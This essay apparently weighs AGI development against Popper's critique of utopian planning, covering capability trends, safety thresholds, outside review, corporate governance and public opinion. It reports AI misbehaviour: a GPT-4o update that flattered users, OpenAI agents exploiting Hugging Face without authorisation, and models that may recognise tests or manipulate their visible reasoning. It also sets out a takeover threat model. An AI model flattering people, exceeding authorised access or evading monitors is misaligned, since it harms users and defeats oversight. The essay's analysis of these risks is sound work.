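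The longest horizons are hard to measure precisely. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) discusses an estimate of about 12 hours for one model, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The tasks are also mostly software problems, so a model with a horizon of 27 hours can't necessarily do three days of an office worker's job. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who read the trend as evidence that AI will soon replace much of the workforce.

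METR also tested models on work that calls for judgement. It asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

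In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published similar evidence in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave agents the main questions of two AI papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The papers' own authors, who knew the problems thoroughly, graded the results. But two papers are a very small sample, and the "yet" in the title is a sensible qualification.

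In July, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere near making the surprising connections between fields that people associate with great discoveries, though he allowed for a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. Four months later, Alpöge and Claude produced their proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean's community certified as correct. The proof fits Narayanan's view that AI does best where success is easy to verify, since a computer can check it. But it makes his claim about creativity much harder to defend.

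### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the most direct test of the AI Futures Project's central claim. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of this acceleration to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

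The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the result as several months ahead of the timetable in *AI 2027*. The result also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 prediction that AI would gradually take on more of AI research without any single moment of breakthrough. A twofold acceleration could be an early point on either path, and another year of measurements would help distinguish them. METR did find that the feedback central to the AI Futures Project's argument probably exists, but Anthropic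 can double the pace of its research without any hospital or court changing how it works.

### What has changed at work

Surveys of people who use AI suggest slower change. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 American and British scientists. On average, they said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and almost half used it every day. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. AI had helped them produce ideas faster than they could test them. Narayanan and Kapoor's account predicts this pattern, although such widespread daily use suggests that the early stages can go quickly when a tool requires little reorganisation.

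The evidence on employment is harder to interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor looked into news reports that companies had laid off software engineers because of AI, and in every case they found a better explanation, such as pressure from investors. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI was a reason. By late May 2026 only one company had said yes, and it accounted for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers affected. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI affects employment mainly by slowing hiring. They cite a study by Federal Reserve economists, who found that the number of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

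A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found a similar pattern across white-collar work. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

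The report names AI only as a possible cause. AI can hardly explain the start of the decline, since ChatGPT was then five months old and few companies had reorganised around it. Higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic are more likely causes. AI may account for more of the gap since then, but the totals can't show how much. If it does, a count of layoffs would miss most of the harm, because it leaves out graduates who never get a first job.

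### A prediction about persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor also made testable predictions. They think that in many fields chance limits how well anyone can do, and that skilled people are already close to that limit, so AI cannot surpass them as it has in chess. In the Knight essay they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The persuasion prediction matters for the pace of change because the AI Futures Project expects advanced AI to shorten the slow stages partly by influencing officials.

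Scott Alexander and his co-authors see no reason why the limit on forecasting accuracy should lie at the human level. Forecasting has improved repeatedly since the 1980s, as researchers identified the best forecasters and found better ways to combine their judgements. At any point, an observer might have mistaken the current record for the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people improved through training and better tools, and that AI is another tool that will help them improve further.

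*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Neither result quite tests the prediction. People usually lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Donating does cost money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in their essay that small charitable gifts are weak evidence, since people often make them willingly. A direct test would compare how well AI and trained people could persuade someone to make a clearly harmful choice for themselves, but few ethics committees would approve it.

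The study does weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. If skilled persuaders were already close to the limit of what anyone could achieve, AI should not have done nearly three times as well as professionals at part of their job. Narayanan and Kapoor can still say their prediction holds as worded, but they have less reason to expect it to keep holding.

### Can small steps add up to total change?

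In most of the economy, AI has so far arrived piece by piece. One hospital tries a diagnostic system and another waits to see the results. These decisions resemble Popper's piecemeal trials, because each covers a single institution and others can learn from it. AI companies are the main exception, since the people who invent a method can use it the next day.

But gradual change can still be large. Narayanan expects people to have fundamentally reorganised work a couple of decades from now, and Altman also expects many small changes to add up to a very large one. Popper did not object to large change in itself, as long as reformers watched the results and kept an open mind about how far to go.

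Gradual adoption of AI often has no such reformer. Suppose that 100,000 employers each use AI to avoid hiring 15 people. Each considers only its own costs, but together they remove 1.5 million jobs. No single employer could restore those jobs by reversing its own decision. Competition also makes AI harder to refuse. In their September restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor note that in fields such as law, rivals use AI to outdo one another without much benefit to society. A law firm that would prefer to do without AI may adopt it because its opponents have.

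Governments can act as the missing reformer if they track the combined effects and change the rules for whole industries. Narayanan and Kapoor think the slow later stages leave time for this, which is one reason they doubt that AI calls for extraordinary government intervention. How much time governments have depends on whether the acceleration METR found at Anthropic spreads to the rest of the economy.

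AGI therefore only partly meets the second mark. Its developers expect it to change all of society, and even their best-known critics on this point agree that AI will transform most work. But AI is reaching institutions at different times, so people can still compare those that have adopted it with those that have not. They would lose that chance if AI spread everywhere before anyone had studied the early results.

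## Can mistakes be found and corrected along the way?

Comparing institutions that have adopted AI with those that haven't is useful only if somebody can still act on the result. The third mark, errors that nobody can trace or undo, matters most to Popper. The developers' main reply is iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger systems so that developers and society can learn from each one before the next.

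### Learning from each release

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) is the best-known early statement of the idea. OpenAI wanted to give people and institutions time to adapt the economy and write regulations "while the stakes are relatively low". It noted that most expert predictions in the field had been wrong, and hoped that experience with weaker systems would minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios.

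By 2025, OpenAI no longer expected a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Developers could learn little about AGI from today's models if it came as a sudden jump, but in a gradual series each model gives them practice for the next. OpenAI contrasted its incremental steps with "working backward from hypothetical end states", which is almost exactly what Popper objected to in blueprints, though OpenAI doesn't mention him.

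OpenAI also said its old view had led it to withhold the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 for fear of misuse. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes this account and argues that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative. If he is right, a developer can believe in gradual progress and still hold a model back until it has studied a smaller one.

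Iterative deployment differs from piecemeal reform in two ways. Popper wanted experiments small enough to limit the damage, but 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Popper's reformer also keeps an open mind about how far to go, while OpenAI was more open-minded about how to release AI than about the goal of building AGI. It wrote in 2023 that it would significantly change its deployment plans if the dangers came to outweigh the benefits, but also that stopping AGI development forever was neither possible nor desirable.

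### How OpenAI withdrew a flattering model

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

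In training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures, called reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

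This is a small version of the problem with adopting ten reforms on the same day. OpenAI could not be sure how much each change had contributed, but it could undo them all at once because it had kept the old model.

OpenAI had also ignored a warning from some expert testers, who said that the model felt slightly off. It had no specific test for flattery, but its other automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so it trusted those results over the testers. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to add tests for flattery and to block future launches over bad behaviour even when the numbers looked good.

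OpenAI's correction of its flattering model was nearly ideal by Popper's standards, but the mistake was unusually easy to correct. It was obvious within days, and it came from one update to a model that ran on OpenAI's own computers. The correction was also incomplete. Experts told Fortune (2025) that flattery was a problem across the industry, and that fully solving it would require more substantial changes to how developers train models. People might never have noticed a model that flattered them only slightly and, over several years, left them less used to disagreement.

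### Setting limits in advance

Withdrawing a product is little help if its first failure is a catastrophe. Several developers have therefore published safety frameworks, in which they name dangerous abilities in advance and tie precautions to them. The level of ability at which a precaution takes effect is a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, contains four:

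| Threshold | Main precautions Anthropic plans |
| --- | --- |
| AI could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons | Filters that block dangerous answers, checks on users exempted from the filters, and security against theft of the model |
| AI could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Similar protections for a wider range of uses, and advice to governments on detecting threats early |
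| AI with access to sensitive systems could carry out sabotage that made a later global catastrophe more likely | Regular public reports on what the models can do, how they behave and how the company monitors them |
| AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress | Much stronger security, records of all critical development work, and outside review of the company's risk reports |

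Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so one year with a gain of about 81 times would count as double the pace.

Any planner should be asked which results would make them change course, and a framework like this gives an answer. Anthropic's answer has become weaker, though. Until February 2026, the company promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It now says it can't commit to this alone, because if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it builds a model that crosses the fourth threshold, can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained,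 and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says admitting such constraints is better than keeping promises the company won't follow in practice, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy since September 2023. Popper would approve of revising rules in light of experience, but a limit is a weak safeguard if the company can move it as it gets closer. The fourth threshold has also become hard to measure. In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out a similar threshold in an earlier version required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

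The best evidence that thresholds can change a developer's behaviour comes from OpenAI. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At a "Critical" threshold, the company must have safeguards in place even during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. A model would reach that level if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

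Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. These decisions were expensive. OpenAI has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

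Besides the threshold, OpenAI was responding to an incident in which some of its AI agents had exploited Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Before the incident, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools. In July, it had also paused internal use of a model that could work on open-ended tasks for long periods. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that monitored use inside the company had revealed behaviour that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI learned from these failures, but one had already affected another company.

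A developer can also limit who gets a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered far better at hacking than earlier models, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much better at finding them. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

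This was closer to Popper's small trial than the GPT-4o launch was, because a few organisations used the model first and Anthropic could have cut off their access. But it only delayed the spread of such abilities. OpenAI wrote in a cybersecurity plan that they were unlikely to stay within a few American laboratories for long.

### Can outsiders check the developers?

Thresholds work only if somebody measures honestly whether a model has reached them. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had on 15 July. Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", so AI had not met the threshold for doubling the pace of progress. SiliconANGLE noted that Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than before.

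METR read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

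METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration, and found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) went further and argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended share-sale filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

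The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic had set its limit at 2. Still, outside evaluators found that a company's public statement was more reassuring than its private one, which readers of the public statement could not have discovered themselves.

METR was only partly independent of Anthropic. It took no payment from Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But it needed Anthropic's permission for access, and Anthropic could remove confidential information from what METR published, though METR had the right to disclose that it had done so. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic could have blocked publication of a lighter review in October.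 Anthropic did not block it or remove anything from it.

The rules also have a gap. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that the company itself judges to have crossed the fourth threshold. If Anthropic underestimates how much AI is speeding up its research, it can postpone the review that would correct the estimate. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can ask for a review earlier.

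Internal checks can fail for longer. Anthropic had promised the right precaution, filters against biological weapons, but disclosed in its August report that they had not run on contractors' conversations with its models between May 2025 and April 2026. The gap covered 133 million conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

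### Mistakes that are hard to undo

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because every user reached the model through the company's computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines and retrain it to remove its safeguards. If researchers later discover a dangerous ability, the developer can publish a warning and a better version, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

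Publishing weights has a Popperian advantage too, because many independent researchers can study the model and find faults its developer missed. But it also makes those faults harder to undo. That is acceptable when the faults are harmless, as in a model that writes bad poems, but far too dangerous when the model could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI advises developers to consider before release how a malicious person could modify a model, which is sensible because they can't fix it afterwards.

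Social effects are hard to correct for a different reason. They may appear years later, when so much else has changed that their cause is hard to identify. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and some doctors objected within two years. Scientists needed decades to establish how badly the lead harmed children, and the United States did not completely ban leaded petrol in road vehicles until 1996. The shortfall in American white-collar jobs already poses the same difficulty, because AI is only one of its possible causes.

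Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, describes a slow harm that could occur even if every model did what its users wanted. Competition could push companies to give AI more and more authority, until people lost control of their institutions. OpenAI could not fix this by withdrawing an update, because no single release would have caused it.

Rapid progress in AI makes mistakes even harder to find and correct. Kinniment and colleagues found that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling every 3.6 months. If that continues, it will grow about tenfold during a one-year trial. By the time a hospital finishes such a trial, the supplier will probably have replaced the model being tested. Some lessons will carry over, such as how doctors respond to a confident wrong answer, but the error rates may not.

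Outside reviews face the same problem. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and at this rate task length would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 from one report to the next. METR published its review almost 3.7 months after the date the August report covered, long enough for task length to double. The review's conclusion was still useful, but by then it described an older generation of models.

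### Does the decisive step allow only one attempt?

Everything so far assumes that people survive their mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the research institute Yudkowsky founded, deny this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't argue from Popper, but if they are right, the last step towards superintelligence has his third mark in its most extreme form. Their argument has roughly five premises:

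1. Developers train AI systems rather than designing them part by part, so they can't choose a system's goals precisely or check what they are.
2. An AI far more capable than people, with goals that differed from ours, would have reason to take control and would be able to.
3. Developers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to do this.
4. The first system strong enough to do it will face choices that no weaker system had, so the good behaviour of weaker systems can't show how it will act.
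5. If that system has the wrong goals, nobody will be able to correct it afterwards.

The methods for giving AI safe goals would therefore have to work at the first attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching a space probe, because engineers can test each part on Earth but can't bring the probe back for repairs. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, and never recovered it, though the agency could at least build another probe.

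Some developers accept the first premise. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that AI is "grown more than designed" and that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company.

The second is much more controversial. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that an AI's power depends on what people allow it to do. The Hugging Face incident weakens that answer, because OpenAI's agents took actions nobody had authorised. But breaking into one company is far from taking over the world, and the incident doesn't show that any AI wants to take control.

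Most replies from people who expect gradual progress concern the third and fourth premises. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky in 2022. He agreed that people must succeed on the first attempt that really matters, but denied that they could learn nothing useful from earlier failures, and said the two claims were easy to confuse. If abilities grow gradually, a tendency to deceive should first appear in systems too weak to do much harm, where researchers can study it. OpenAI's incidents in the summer of 2026 were warnings of this kind, and the company changed its training because of them.

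Gradual progress makes people much safer only if the lessons from one system carry over to the next. Otherwise, it just divides one dangerous step into many. Suppose developers build twenty increasingly capable systems, each strong enough to be fatal if it has the wrong goals, and each with a 1% chance of having them. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If what developers learn from each system halves the risk from the next, the total falls to about 2%.

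Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that findings from weaker AIs will carry over to AIs strong enough to escape. A cashier who knows the manager is watching will leave the till alone whether or not he is honest, and an AI too weak to escape has a similar reason to behave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

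According to Pachocki, OpenAI mainly checks whether its training works by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. He says this is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that it expected the final stages of the transition to go quickly even if the start was slow. The warnings could therefore become harder to read when people have the least time to respond.

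One objection to the fifth premise is that a system with the wrong goals would have opponents, including other powerful AI systems. Pachocki wants to build such defences and considers them the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly. They would help only if developers had given the defending systems the right goals, which is the same problem again. But the defenders would not need to be perfect, because if developers trained them in different ways, they might not all fail in the same way at the same time.

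None of this proves that the decisive step allows only one attempt, and the second premise in particular remains speculative. But a Popperian can object without that proof, because Popper's reformer chooses steps whose failure people can notice and repair, and nobody has yet shown that people could do this with superintelligence. The developers have corrected several serious mistakes in their current systems, which is good evidence that they can correct similar ones. But Pachocki believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer".

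## Who decides, and has the public agreed?

If no laboratory can safely keep scaling at full speed for much longer, somebody will have to decide when to slow down. The fourth mark of a utopian project is rule by a small group that can carry out its plan and disregard objectors. Whether the pursuit of AGI has this mark depends on who can overrule or remove the leaders of the AI companies.

### Popper's question about rulers

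Popper (1988), in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, an article for The Economist, asked how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. Modern democracies do this by letting a majority vote the government out. Popper complained that political thinkers from Plato to Marx had asked the wrong question, which was who should rule, and had given answers such as the best people or the workers.

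Popper valued the vote because any ruler may turn out badly, and a peaceful way to dismiss him limits the harm. He did not claim that majorities are usually right, and he pointed out that people have voted for dictatorship. People need a way to dismiss even a well-meaning ruler. Popper wrote that a benevolent dictator would still rob everyone else of their responsibility. He quoted Pericles of Athens, who said that only a few people may originate a policy but everyone can judge it.

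Popper asked what people can do about bad rulers. He was writing about governments, but the question is also worth asking about the leaders of AI companies, who can't tax or imprison anyone but make decisions that could affect everyone. Even if Sam Altman and Dario Amodei seem trustworthy today, the question remains what other people could do if either man used his power badly.

### Who can overrule OpenAI's leaders?

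On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and four days later OpenAI announced that he was coming back. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board, including Helen Toner. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), an independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than concern about safety. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not make the decision last against opposition from employees and investors.

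OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. It owned only 26% of the Group when the reorganisation took effect, slightly less than Microsoft did, so its control depends on special voting rights.

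The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest veto power. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, it can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker reports that Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

These checks are weaker than they look because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board, so they would be overruling themselves. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. Both attend the Group's board meetings without a vote.

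The Foundation also has a large financial interest in growth. Its stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the settlement is better than earlier proposals but told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for directors in this position "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". If OpenAI sells shares to the public, it will gain more owners with a reason to oppose an expensive halt. In June, Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that the company had filed confidential papers for a public sale but had not decided when to hold it.

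Not For Private Gain's *November update* identifies another limit on the Foundation's control. Only the Foundation can appoint the Group's directors, but others can also remove them, even when the Foundation wants to keep them.

The Foundation's own directors choose their successors. Voters come closest to having a say through the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who are elected and can take a charity to court if it abandons its purpose. They used this power to obtain conditions in 2025, after nearly a year of talks. It is a real check, but it would be slow to stop a model that was about to be released.

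### Who can overrule Anthropic's founders?

Anthropic (2026) completed its first sale of shares to the public on 20 November. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) sets out five kinds of share, which separate control of the company from ownership of its profits:

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
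| F | A company set up by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | No votes, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |

Investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. All Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the general vote, and their holders have no say over the trust's directors.

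The trust is therefore the main body that could overrule the founders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, under arrangements meant to prevent them from having a financial interest in the company. They elect four of the seven directors, and the board can dismiss the chief executive, which gives Anthropic a partial answer to Popper's question.

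But the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trustees choose their own successors and that the agreement governing the trust isn't public, so outsiders can't read the conditions under which somebody could change or dissolve it. The same post shows that a single vacancy can remove the trust's majority on the board. In early October, before the share sale, one of the trust's four seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The company's rules let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie.

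In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the new arrangements as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over afterwards. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board will split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed. Only about a third of the directors would then face election each year. This makes a hostile takeover harder, which matters if the buyer might misuse the technology, but it also means that removing bad directors takes longer.

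Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule giving the board the final say over whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That answers the question of who should rule, which Popper wanted people to stop asking. The founders may well be good stewards, but they helped choose the first trustees, and nobody outside the company and its trust can vote any of them out.

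Other developers have fewer checks of this kind. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't dismiss him.

### Is the choice of what to build a political one?

Companies normally decide what to build without asking the public, and few people object when the product is something like a better battery. *Unsocial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart, argues that AGI is different because the goal itself depends on political and social choices that developers present as technical ones.

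Philosophers call "intelligence" a thick concept because it both describes and evaluates. "Health" is another, since a doctor who calls a patient healthy reports facts about the body but also judges that its condition is good. Calling behaviour intelligent likewise partly expresses approval, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which abilities matter.

Definitions of AGI reflect these decisions. OpenAI's Charter defines it by economically valuable work, which leaves out much of what parents do for their children. Mustafa Suleyman has proposed testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested asking a machine to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. A system could pass Suleyman's test without being able to handle physical objects. Researchers trying to pass his test would build different machines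 from those trying to pass Wozniak's, and different people would benefit.

*Unsocial Intelligence* concludes that when only large corporations promote their visions of AGI, whose values prevail becomes "a question of power divorced from legitimacy". It calls for more democratic ways to decide which kinds of machine intelligence are worth having.

The paper is right that no definition is neutral, but this doesn't show that the public should decide. Novelists also make choices based on their values, and nobody thinks readers should vote on the plot, but readers can ignore a bad novel. The case for public control of AGI depends on how much it affects people who had no part in the choice, and the developers themselves say it will affect everyone.

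### What happened when the companies asked

Altman accepts part of this argument. He wrote in April 2026 that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, "not just made by AI labs". Both OpenAI and Anthropic have experimented with asking for public input.

In May 2023 OpenAI announced "Democratic inputs to AI", a programme that gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways for people to decide how AI should behave. OpenAI said at the start that the results would not bind it. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. One of the winners asked 500 Americans which values should guide ChatGPT's answers to people in difficult situations, such as someone considering an abortion, rather than which answers they preferred. It found more agreement than might be expected on such topics. Other teams found that people's opinions changed often and that it was hard to reach people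 with poor internet access.

OpenAI followed this with a survey of more than 1,000 people in 19 countries, published in August 2025. The participants ranked possible answers to sensitive questions, and OpenAI compared their preferences with its written rules for its models. The preferences mostly matched the rules, and OpenAI changed some of the rules where they didn't.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, went further in 2023 by training a model on the public's instructions. Anthropic uses a written list of principles, called a constitution, to train its models. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 principles and cast more than 38,000 votes on Polis, a website where people agree or disagree with one another's short statements. The researchers removed duplicates and turned the statements with wide support into a constitution, which overlapped with Anthropic's own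 by about half. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities.

The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test. Anthropic later added the experiment's principle on respecting disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

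The experiment showed that ordinary people can write usable rules for an AI without making it less capable. It is weaker as an example of democracy, because the researchers chose the participants, decided which statements to discard and rewrote the rest, and Anthropic decided what to do with the result. All of these projects were also about how a model should behave once a company had built it, rather than whether to build AGI, how quickly, or who should own it. A participant who wanted OpenAI to stop could say so, but the programme gave OpenAI no reason to take that answer into account.

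### What the polls show

The companies did not ask the public whether it agreed to the project, but pollsters have. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults shortly before publishing it. Of these, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

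The 64% combines two groups who want different things. People who chose "never" reject the project, whereas many AI researchers could agree to wait for proof of safety. Waiting also sounds as if it has no downside. If the question had mentioned delayed cures, or a rival country building AGI first, fewer people might have chosen to wait.

An earlier case shows how much wording can matter. In spring 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. YouGov asked Americans about a pause in several ways and found 58% to 61% in favour. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, worded its question differently and found 51% in favour and 25% against. With 2,000 respondents, chance usually moves a result by about two percentage points, so the wording probably explains part of the seven-to-ten-point gap. But supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to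 one in every version.

Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed AI development. The question was about regulation, and a person can favour strict rules for AI without wanting to stop its development.

The polls make it hard for a developer to claim that the public has agreed to the present course. But they don't show that most Americans want to ban superintelligence, and they leave out nearly everyone outside the United States. Popper would have asked what people could do about a policy they had come to oppose, and he would not have treated a poll as proof that the majority was right.

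### "There is no central planner"

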